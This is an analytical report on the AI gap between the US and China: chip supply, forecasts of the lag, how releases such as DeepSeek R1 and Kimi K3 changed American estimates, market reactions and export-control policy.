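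Even Huawei's own chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but produce only a ninth as much computing power.

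Chinese companies have begun to train models on domestic chips as well as run them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. The number of chips is believable, since Horinger alone has twice as many. The time and money Meituan needed would be better evidence of China's position, because Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

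### Forecasting the next model

If Chinese progress depends mainly on American models, the next strong Chinese release should follow soon after an American one and be good at the same things. It should also come later if American developers block distillation. If progress is mainly home-grown, releases should continue at their present pace, and a company's small research models should remain a good guide to its large ones, as Kimi Linear was to K3. A chip shortage would affect China in either case, probably through fewer large models and tighter limits on their use.

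A simple formula shows how much the difference matters. Let s be China's speed of progress without American inputs, as a share of American speed. Then

lag after t months = lag now + (1 − s) × t

If the lag starts at four months, it stays there when s = 1 and grows to ten months after a year when s = 0.5.

There may soon be real figures to put into it. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government and American developers moved simultaneously against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. The faster China's lag grows, the greater its dependence. A rise from four months to nine over a year would put s at about 0.58,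 meaning China could keep up more than half the American pace alone. The same rise in six months would put s at only about 0.17.

The first Chinese models of 2027 will be poor evidence for or against home-grown ability, because their developers will have trained them largely with chips and data obtained before the restrictions. If the lag were still short at the end of 2027, that would be a much better sign of it, provided the restrictions had cut off those supplies.

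## How releases changed American estimates of China

In 2024, well-known Americans often said China was years behind in AI. Since R1's release, most estimates have been in months, and in July 2026 some commentators briefly spoke of weeks. The gap that testers measured changed much less than these estimates did.

### Estimates before R1

By May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the American lead over China at two to three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* reports a common belief that OpenAI and other American start-ups had the same lead. That estimate was probably too high even then. Epoch AI later compared models released since 2023 and found that China had trailed by seven months on average and never by more than 14.

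Some people disagreed at the time. The Washington Times (2024) reported that one speaker at a February symposium said Americans should treat Chinese developers as "very meaningfully caught up", though the best models were still American. The speaker cited an open-source model from a company run by Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China.

Eric Schmidt changed his mind about the US lead over China before R1 appeared. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reported that he said at Harvard in November 2024 that the United States was falling behind, though he had said there a year earlier that it was ahead. Chinese firms seemed to have assembled enough chips despite US controls. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, Schmidt named Alibaba's Qwen among the models that had disproved an estimate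 that the US led by two to two and a half years. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models openly, so open releases had probably changed at least one influential person's mind without any public alarm.

The US government had also received a much shorter estimate. Before releasing its first reasoning model in September 2024, OpenAI told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. The Washington Times (2025) attributes this account to Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials. DeepSeek's breakthrough came five months later. Mulligan said the shock was that the first company to catch up was Chinese.

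OpenAI had correctly judged how fast someone could copy its method but was wrong about who would do it first. An official who heard "four to six months" and assumed that another American company would be first could still have believed that China was years behind.

### The alarm over R1

Eleven days after R1's release, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, collected colleagues' reactions in *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025). He wrote that many Americans were calling the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. His colleague Rush Doshi divided the commentators into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers thought DeepSeek had used more chips than it could admit, so export controls still mattered. The hypers thought the company had evaded the controls, innovated around them or both, so the controls were a mistake. The two groups disagreed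 about how DeepSeek had built the model, and running it could not settle that question.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind at the time and explains why it looked closer. Companies had just begun to train models to reason, so that training was still cheap. DeepSeek's app was free and showed users the model's reasoning as it worked, which made R1 seem better than it was. Many people had also misread the $6 million training bill.

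R1's release date also made it look more impressive. The model came out just before several American ones, and in thezvi's account it was clear within two weeks that American laboratories were still ahead. Until then, observers were comparing a new Chinese model with American models that were about to be replaced. thezvi is arguing against people who use Chinese releases to oppose AI regulation, and has a motive to play down R1, but the point about timing applies to any launch-day comparison.

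Public estimates of China's lag behind the United States became much shorter. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, predicted a very close competition in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also described the race as very close in a speech reported in Alper's *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025). By 2026 the estimates were longer again, including those of Sacks in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

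| Date | Who | China's estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3 to 6 months |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | "Maybe" 3 to 6 months |
| April 2026, before V4 | Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in Chan's testimony to a House committee | "Several months or more" |
| April 2026, after V4 | Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt of CFR | About 7 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI, after testing V4-Pro | About 8 months |
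| May 2026 | Dario Amodei | 6 to 12 months, in the most dangerous cyber capabilities |
| June 2026 | David Sacks | 6 to 9 months |

Sacks's estimate of the American lead over China grew by about three months in a year when Chinese companies released a series of strong models. A release can lengthen the estimated lead if the model is weaker than people feared, or if the leader has advanced in the meantime. Both times, Sacks concluded that heavy regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead.

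### Why V4 caused so little alarm

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and the reaction was muted. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), McGuire and Brandt both found the model consistent with the seven-month American lead that experts already assumed. DeepSeek conceded in its technical report that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months, although its benchmark comparisons implied a smaller gap. McGuire added that V4-Pro cost more than other Chinese models of similar quality, and that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve it to most customers. A third fellow, Michael Horowitz, thought it mattered more which country's AI other people adopt, a race that a cheap second-best model can win.

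V4 was about as far behind as R1 had been. thezvi's figure for R1 and CAISI's for V4 are both about eight months, though they come from different methods. Americans reacted so differently largely because they had expected different things, and a standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates shows how large that effect can be. It assumes that the errors in both follow bell curves:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (evidence − old estimate), where w = u² ÷ (u² + e²)

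Here u is the uncertainty of the old estimate and e the uncertainty of the evidence, both as standard deviations. All the numbers that follow are invented. An observer in January 2025 expects a lag of 18 months, with an uncertainty of 6, and then sees evidence of a 4-month lag, with an uncertainty of 3:

w = 36 ÷ (36 + 9) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 18 − 0.8 × 14 = 6.8 months

An observer in April 2026 expects 6 months, with an uncertainty of 2, and sees the same evidence:

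w = 4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 0.31, so the new estimate is 6 − 0.31 × 2 ≈ 5.4 months

The January observer's estimate falls by more than 11 months and the April observer's by about half a month. The January observer's initial estimate was further from the evidence, and the observer was also less sure of it and so gave the evidence more weight. With an uncertainty of 2 instead of 6, the January observer's estimate would have fallen only to 13.7 months.

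The January observer ends with an estimate of 6.8 months and an uncertainty of about 2.7, which is close to where the April observer starts. R1 therefore helped make V4 unsurprising. A later release could shock Americans as much as R1 did only if they had gone back to believing in a long lead, or if the new model were far ahead of the trend.

### Kimi K3 and the first impression

By this reasoning, Kimi K3 should have caused little alarm. Ethan Mollick, an American professor who writes about AI, thought it was roughly as capable as one would expect a Chinese model to be in July 2026, but predicted that people would treat it as another R1 anyway. thezvi, who quotes Mollick, reports that a preliminary and unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line.

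On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and alarm in Washington, but warned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* omitted most of that caution and said America's "commanding lead" was gone. Both articles relied on the voting site Arena, where K3 had come first in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks called the result concerning because no Chinese model had led that ranking before.

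Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a gap of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The gap can be measured in weeks if it is counted from the launch dates of the models that K3 nearly matched. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, scaling01 counts 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. All three models were less than two months old.

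thezvi counted back to a different model. K3 still seemed clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7, so the lag had to be at least three months. Because Mythos Preview was not public, it counts in a comparison of what each country possessed but not in the public lag.

Fedasiuk's conclusion also required great trust in launch-day scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer expected a lag of 7 months, with an uncertainty of 2 months, and K3's scores suggested a lag of 1 month. If the observer thought such scores could easily be off by 3 months, the estimate would fall to 5.2 months. It would fall to 2.2 months only if the observer thought they were off by no more than about a month. That confidence would also make the mistake harder to correct, because the observer would be quite sure of the new estimate. A later test that suggested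 a lag of 6 months, with an uncertainty of 2 months, would raise the estimate only to 2.8 months.

UK AISI and CAISI published the first government evaluation of K3 a week after its launch. They ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best American models. It beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model and until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, and got six steps further than it in a simulated attack. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

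The two governments' test results partly supported the view in an early opinion piece, summarised by OODA Loop, that K3 was good but below the frontier and probably lacked dangerous hacking skills. The results did not contradict the Arena ranking, because the governments tested hacking, not website design. Private testers corrected the estimates of K3's general ability. Raschka's comparison put K3 about three months behind when its weights came out, and the unofficial Epoch AI score implied about six months.

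Expert opinion stayed divided after the test. In an interview in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), McGuire said the joint assessment had put K3 close to six months behind in hacking. The assessment gave no figure in months, so six months was McGuire's own reading. In the July 30 podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026), Chan said that K3 had surprised many in Washington and that the gap was much smaller than people had thought. Many had expected China to need months, if not more than a year, to match Mythos.

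Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects had taken a middle position in the first days. The table compares what people thought before and after K3.

| Who | Lag before K3 | Lag after K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Fedasiuk | 6 to 8 months, as the conventional view | "A matter of weeks" |
| Nathan Lambert | 6 to 9 months, as the debated range | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |
| thezvi | Longer than after K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
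| Chris McGuire | About 7 months | 6 to 8 months |

McGuire's estimate hardly changed between April and the end of July. McGuire, who supports tighter export controls, used both V4 and K3 to argue that the existing controls were working but had too many loopholes. Fedasiuk's estimate, written soonest after the launch, changed the most.

Some press reports exaggerated how far behind China had been, which made K3 look like a bigger jump. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said that China had been up to five years behind before it narrowed the gap to a few months, but five years is more than four times the longest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Reporters can also misread the newer figures. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) said that K3.1 Pro had reached an American model's level within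 93 days. It had taken 64 days, and 93 days was Raschka's figure for the lag a month later.

### Surveys and official assessments

Seth and Quaggin report that in a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 36 percent of US adults said China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent called them equal and 33 percent were unsure. Pew published the results on July 23, during the argument about K3, but had asked the questions between June 22 and 28, so K3 cannot have influenced the answers.

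People abroad had a similar impression. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that when the consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, clear majorities in 11 of them thought China was ahead. None of the general measurements of the lag supports that view.

In September 2025, Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 15 percent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. These polls asked different questions at different times, and none compared opinion before and after a release. They show that much of the public was already pessimistic before K3, but they don't show whether R1 was the reason.

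Official assessments changed slowly and in vaguer terms. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment described China as seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to Dawn. The 2026 edition called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The newer phrase describes China's current rank rather than its ambition, but it doesn't indicate how close China is to the United States.

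DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, which found that China's progress on language and reasoning models had narrowed the gap with the United States in 2024. The report came out in December 2025, 11 months after R1, but this finding covered the year before R1. The Pentagon was more worried about how China could use the models than about how they ranked, and listed help with cyber operations, military decisions and influence campaigns. A model several months behind the frontier could do much of that work, so a longer lag would not have removed the threat the Pentagon described.

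R1 drew more attention to a fear that some officials in Washington already had. In 2024, before R1's release, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people.

Stanford University's AI Index, the most widely read annual survey of the field, gave a different impression from the government's testers. The 2025 edition found Chinese models near parity with American ones on two key benchmarks, although American institutions had produced 40 notable models in 2024 and Chinese institutions 15, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). The 2026 edition found that the gap in Arena scores had shrunk from more than 300 points in May 2023 to almost nothing by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

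CAISI consistently found that Chinese models lagged American ones. Its evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models put them behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking also lagged, but noted that more Chinese companies were now competing at their country's frontier. This matters because a country with several companies close behind the leader is a stronger rival than a country with only one, even if the lag is the same.

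### Sputnik and the missile gap

The case for comparing R1 with Sputnik rests mainly on how each changed American beliefs. In both cases, Americans had assumed a comfortable lead, and then a rival publicly did something that others could check. Amateurs could pick up Sputnik's radio signal in 1957, and programmers could download R1. The Diplomat argues that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at 2 percent of the price. It concludes that money and chips no longer protect the leader, that no laboratory can keep an advantage for long, and that US export controls had become much less effective.

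Huw Roberts's 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, defines such a moment as one in which a rival surpasses the United States, and finds that R1 was not one. DeepSeek had trained on chips bought before the export controls of October 2023 covered them, so its success was little evidence of the controls' later effect. Western companies already knew many of its techniques. Because DeepSeek had published its models, those companies could also adopt the improvements and run them on far more computing power, an opportunity the Soviet Union had not given the United States in 1957.

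Roberts thought a real Sputnik moment could come in two ways. China might adopt AI across its economy faster than the United States, a difference Americans would notice only slowly, or it might succeed with a different kind of AI that American companies had neglected. Either could begin without the release of a downloadable model.

The later evidence supports Roberts under RUSI's definition, since testers still found Chinese models months behind in December 2026. The Diplomat was right that the gap could close quickly, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still ahead almost two years later. The comparison does accurately describe how Americans felt.

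The aftermath of Sputnik better illustrates the risks of judging a country by one success. The rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians spoke of a "missile gap", including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from spy satellites, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers.

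Sputnik was an index in Jervis's sense, because nobody can fake a satellite. It proved that Soviet engineers could build and fly a rocket of that size. The number of missiles depended on factories, launch sites, budgets and a decision to build them, and the satellite gave no evidence of these. The analysts had excellent evidence about quality but very little about quantity, so they based their estimates of quantity on what Soviet industry might be able to produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them with boasts about mass production, which he could make whether or not they were true. In fact the missile was huge, slow to fuel and expensive to base, and the Soviet government deployed only a few while it waited for better ones.

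thezvi warns that a "missile gap" story about AI has taken hold since R1, because both China's admirers and its fiercest American critics want to hear that China has caught up. An AI model differs from a missile in that anyone can copy the weights at almost no cost. But every copy needs chips to run on. Suppose two countries both have K3 and run it on groups of 64 chips, Moonshot's recommended minimum. If one has 64,000 suitable chips and the other 640,000, again invented figures, they can run 1,000 and 10,000 copies at once. Their scores on every benchmark would be identical, although one could write ten times as much software, or attack ten times as many networks, in the same time.

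DeepSeek's shortage of chips and Moonshot's halt in subscriptions were signs of limited computing capacity. Both were visible within days but drew less attention than the models' benchmark scores. American agencies corrected their estimate of Soviet missiles by photographing launch sites and counting what was there. The nearest equivalent for AI is estimating the number of chips from satellite images of data centres.

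## How investors read the releases

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek was raising questions about American technological dominance. Share prices are poor evidence of that dominance because they reflect the profits investors expect from particular companies. A cheap Chinese model can hurt an American chipmaker while helping the many American companies that use AI.

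*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares how markets moved after the two launches. For each company or index, Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, calculated the percentage change between the closing prices on the first and last days of a short window. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in July 2026, so Taboga used futures from cryptocurrency exchanges for those two companies. These futures are thinly traded, so their prices may be less reliable.

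| | R1: January 24–27, 2025 | K3: July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly US technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Z.ai (listed in Hong Kong as Zhipu) | not listed | −35.1% |
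| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | none | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | none | −1.8% |

### Cheap computing and a new competitor

Taboga thinks investors read R1 as news about how much computing AI needs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. If other developers could train and run models as cheaply, they would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed. The losses among electricity companies described in Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* support this reading. Investors had expected these companies to profit from powering data centres and were evidently worried about demand for electricity, which has little to do with which country leads in AI.

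K3 brought no such news about costs. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, and the model used about twice as many tokens as a typical one. Running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' general index cost $2,437 with K3, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Taboga thinks investors learned that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price. This was worst for companies that sell little besides models, such as Z.ai and MiniMax. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open models, but they have other businesses that can profit from AI, and their shares barely moved.

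The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table, because Z.ai and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025 and nobody knows whether their shares would have fallen as much after R1. Companies listed both times are better evidence, and they partly support Taboga. Nvidia fell much less in July than in January, while Alphabet and Meta, which develop models themselves, fell more. But chip companies still lost almost twice as much as the Nasdaq 100 in July, which competition from another model supplier does not explain.

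### Why R1's fall came a week late

DeepSeek published R1's weights and paper on January 20, when US markets were closed for a holiday. American investors had four trading days to react before the crash. The $5.576 million training cost had been public since December.

More people began paying attention over the following weekend. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Sunday, January 26. Google searches for DeepSeek in the United States peaked two days later. Taboga also attributes the delay to the time that figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model took to circulate. Investors seem to have reacted to other people's assessments of R1, since the evidence in the release had hardly changed. Chip shares rallied the day after the sell-off but didn't recover all their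 losses, and some analysts were already calling the sell-off overdone, according to *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025).

Investors reacted to K3 almost at once, ten days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. By early afternoon on July 17, Z.ai's shares were down 23 percent, according to InfoQuest's *Zhipu AI Shares Dive 23%* (2026). Traders had only the online service, Moonshot's launch scores and a few early outside tests to judge the model by. A large fall in share prices therefore does not show that anyone has examined a model carefully.

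### What else was happening in July

Taboga does not claim that either model caused the price changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July fighting between the United States and Iran resumed and chip shares fell more widely. Taboga does not try to separate these influences, and warns against treating the figures as upper limits, since other news could have hidden part of a model's effect as easily as added to it.

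The hour of K3's launch makes the July figures especially hard to interpret. Moonshot released it in the early hours of July 17 in Beijing, according to Zhang (2026), in *Zhipu Plunges, and Kimi Is Only the Trigger*. Taboga measures from the close on July 15, so the window includes a full day of trading in Hong Kong before the launch. TechWeb's *Zhipu Falls More than 28%, MiniMax More than 15%* (2026) gives Z.ai's loss on July 17 alone as 28.49 percent, from which the previous day's change follows:

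change on July 16 = (1 − 0.351) ÷ (1 − 0.2849) − 1 ≈ −9 percent

K3 could not have caused that 9 percent fall unless news of it had leaked. The same calculation suggests that most of the SOX index's fall also came early. DoNews' *Moonshot Brings a "Third Shock"* (2026) reports that the index lost 4.29 percent on July 16, when K3 launched hours after New York trading opened. That leaves a fall of about 1.6 percent for July 17, the first full day of US trading after the launch.

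Some of the pressure on chip shares came from South Korea. Sixteen funds that magnify the daily gains and losses of Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix, two large makers of memory chips, had opened there in May. A fund that promises double the daily return has to hold shares worth twice its own assets. When the share price falls, the fund's assets shrink faster than its holdings, so it has to sell:

required sale = 2 × fund assets × fall in the share price

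*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) describes a day when SK Hynix fell 9.9 percent and leveraged ETFs held 21.5 trillion won. The funds had to sell about 4.3 trillion won of SK Hynix shares, regardless of investors' views of the company. Regulators froze new listings of these funds on July 16, hours before K3 was released.

Z.ai also had problems of its own. *Teacher against Student* (Ren, 2026) gives its peak share price as HK$2,980. On July 8 some early shareholders became free to sell, and the next day the company announced a sale of new shares at HK$1,588. By the close on July 16, before K3 was released, the price had fallen to about HK$1,550, roughly 48 percent below the peak.

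Even so, K3 probably did hurt Z.ai. Z.ai shares fell far more on July 17 than the main index of Hong Kong technology shares, which lost 4.37 percent, and they fell another 19.56 percent on the next trading day. Zhang points out that K3 and GLM-5.2 were aimed at the same customers, who could now consider running K3 themselves instead of paying Z.ai. IT-Times' *AI Market in Upheaval* (2026) reports that Z.ai and MiniMax shares fell sharply again in October when Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro. A second fall after a Moonshot announcement makes it less likely that the first was a coincidence.

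Estimates for unlisted companies deserve more suspicion. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes an analyst who said that valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by a combined $314 billion. If both had fallen by 5 percent, as OpenAI's futures did over the period Taboga studied, their combined value beforehand would have been about $6.3 trillion. The analyst presumably used different prices or a longer period.

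### Studies that allow for market movements

Other researchers have tried to remove the effect of general market movements. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, and call the rest of its movement an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it follows the market. Suppose a chipmaker has an α of zero and a β of 2, both invented. If the market falls 1.5 percent, the predicted loss is 3 percent, so if the share loses 17 percent, the abnormal return is −14 percent. A weakness of this method is that if R1 itself pulled the market down, the correction removes part of R1's effect.

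Zhao used a more elaborate version with three factors and found an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent for American AI providers and hardware suppliers between January 21 and 28, 2025. Among other American companies, those that had discussed generative AI in earlier calls with investors gained 1.2 percent relative to those that had not, which Zhao estimates was worth about $200 billion across 733 companies. Many investors evidently thought a Chinese release was good for American business. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money or had trade secrets to protect, as one would expect if investors valued a cheap model that companies could run privately.

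In mainland China, shares in computing hardware companies rose after R1's release. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, studied 152 AI-related companies and found that 38 in chips, servers and similar equipment had an average abnormal return of about 15 percent over the next ten trading days. If investors had concluded only that AI needs less computing, these shares should have fallen along with Nvidia's. Investors may have expected China's AI companies to grow and buy more Chinese equipment. Chinese chipmakers' shares also rose on the first trading day after the weekend of K3's launch, with Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation gaining as much as 5.4 percent in Shanghai. These gains are the best sign in the market data that investors had raised their opinion of China's AI industry as a whole.

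Li's other results are less reliable. Over 20 trading days, the full group of 152 companies gained 3.6 percent relative to an index of large Chinese companies but lost 4.2 percent relative to an index of smaller ones. The choice of index reverses the sign here, although Li says it does not affect the conclusions. The study also treats each company on each day in the window as a separate piece of evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

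A fall like the one after R1 is unusual for an AI release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures a company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price follows growth in AI use. Around releases by leading developers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed shares in the least exposed by 1.7 percent over five days. After adjusting for other influences, the difference was 0.9 percent and only weakly significant.

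Investors may also care more about whether a model is open than where it comes from. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 23 open and 24 closed releases. Interest rates on 30-year US government bonds rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open releases and fell by 0.13 to 0.18 around closed ones. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between open releases from Chinese developers and those from other developers. The reason for the pattern is unclear. The results for American technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.

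### American spending after R1

American spending on AI grew after the crash of January 2025, which suggests that investors were wrong to expect AI to need far fewer chips. On January 24, the last trading day before the crash, Meta said it would make $60 billion to $65 billion of capital investments that year. By October it had raised the range to $70 billion to $72 billion. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. The Bank for International Settlements noted in *Markets shrug off trade conflicts* (2025) that US shares had reached record highs by September 2025, with large technology companies doing better than the rest.

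Cheaper AI can increase total spending on computing if growth in use more than offsets the lower price, which economists call the Jevons paradox. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 7.49 trillion a year later, about 14 times as many. At that rate of growth, the total computing needed would have fallen only if the computing per token had dropped to less than about a fourteenth of its earlier level. By July 2026 the weekly total was 58 trillion. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens, and some of its growth came from customers who had used other services before.

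The same figures show Chinese and open models gaining market share. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 64 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 23 percent in July 2026. But the number of tokens they processed grew almost 40-fold, so American developers could lose a large share of this market and still need many more chips.

This does not show that R1 caused the increase. Meta and others had large spending plans before the crash and might have spent more if DeepSeek had never existed. But the figures do rule out the simplest fear of January 2025, that cheap Chinese models would soon make American data centres unnecessary.

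### Chinese investment, planned and prompted

Some of the Chinese investment that followed R1's release was already under way before it. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan on January 17, 2025, three days before DeepSeek released R1. Officials therefore cannot have been responding to the market's reaction, though they may have known that Chinese models were improving.

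Alibaba's plan is a harder case. In February 2025 the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The announcement came a month after R1, and it looks like a response. But Alibaba's capital spending had already reached about 32 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024. Twelve quarters at that rate come to

12 × 32 billion = 384 billion yuan

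So Alibaba was promising to roughly maintain the pace it had reached before R1. R1's release may have made managers more confident that they could sustain that pace, or led them to announce the plan.

To show that a release caused an investment, a researcher would need the company's last budget before the release and its first one afterwards. The change between the two should also be larger than at similar companies with less reason to care about the model. Order dates would help too, because much of the spending in the first months after a release comes from earlier decisions. Companies commit to buildings and chips well before they pay for them.

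Companies' adoption of DeepSeek is easier to trace to the release. In 2025 Zhao asked listed Chinese companies, through websites where investors can question them, whether they had deployed DeepSeek's models. Of the 922 that replied, 23.2 percent said they had and another 31.6 percent said they planned to. Few can have planned to use the models before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Some companies may have exaggerated because investors were reading the answers, and even an honest yes could mean a small trial or a large purchase of servers.

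Moonshot also began raising money well before it released K3, its most famous model. Ren reports that it raised $500 million in late 2025, more than $700 million in February 2026 and about $2 billion in May, two months before the release. Investors may have been funding K3's development, but they did not yet know how the public would receive it. Within days of the launch, Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of $30 billion, about 100 times its annual recurring revenue, which had reached $300 million in June.

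K3 plausibly raised the valuation Moonshot could ask for. Ren reports that Moonshot's daily sales grew at least sixfold after the launch, though the company soon had to turn new subscribers away. However, its recurring revenue had already grown by half in the two months before June, so the valuation would probably have risen without K3. Comparing the valuation with the price investors paid in May, adjusted for that growth, would give a rough estimate of K3's contribution.

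Investors' reaction to DeepSeek's releases is even harder to measure. The company's reported $15 billion fundraising came 21 months after R1, when investors could also judge V4 and its later work. Calculating DeepSeek's valuation from that amount would also require knowing what share of the company the investors received.

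## How Washington turned releases into policy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow its AI progress. DeepSeek and Moonshot released strong models anyway, and Americans who looked at the same models gave the government contradictory advice. Some said the controls had failed, some that they had made Chinese engineers more efficient, and some that they were working but had too many loopholes. Washington has since tightened the chip restrictions, loosened them, and argued about whether American companies should use the models.

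### What a strong model implies about chip controls

Each conclusion depends on something that the released model cannot show.

| Conclusion | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls failed | Chinese developers can approach the frontier with the chips the controls leave them | The models turn out to depend on chips bought before the controls, smuggled chips or American models' answers |
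| The controls spurred efficiency | Scarcity led to methods that developers would otherwise have found later or not at all | Developers with plenty of chips find equally efficient methods just as fast |
| The controls work and need tightening | More computing makes better models, China cannot make enough chips, and Washington can close the loopholes | Chinese models keep pace long after the loopholes close |

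R1 is weak evidence that the controls failed. As Roberts noted, DeepSeek bought its chips before the October 2023 rules covered them. Models from 2026 are better evidence, since their developers had more time to run short of chips, but K3's weights do not show which chips Moonshot used. Concluding that the controls failed also holds them to a high standard. Officials wanted to slow China down, and the controls could have done that even if China is only three months behind.

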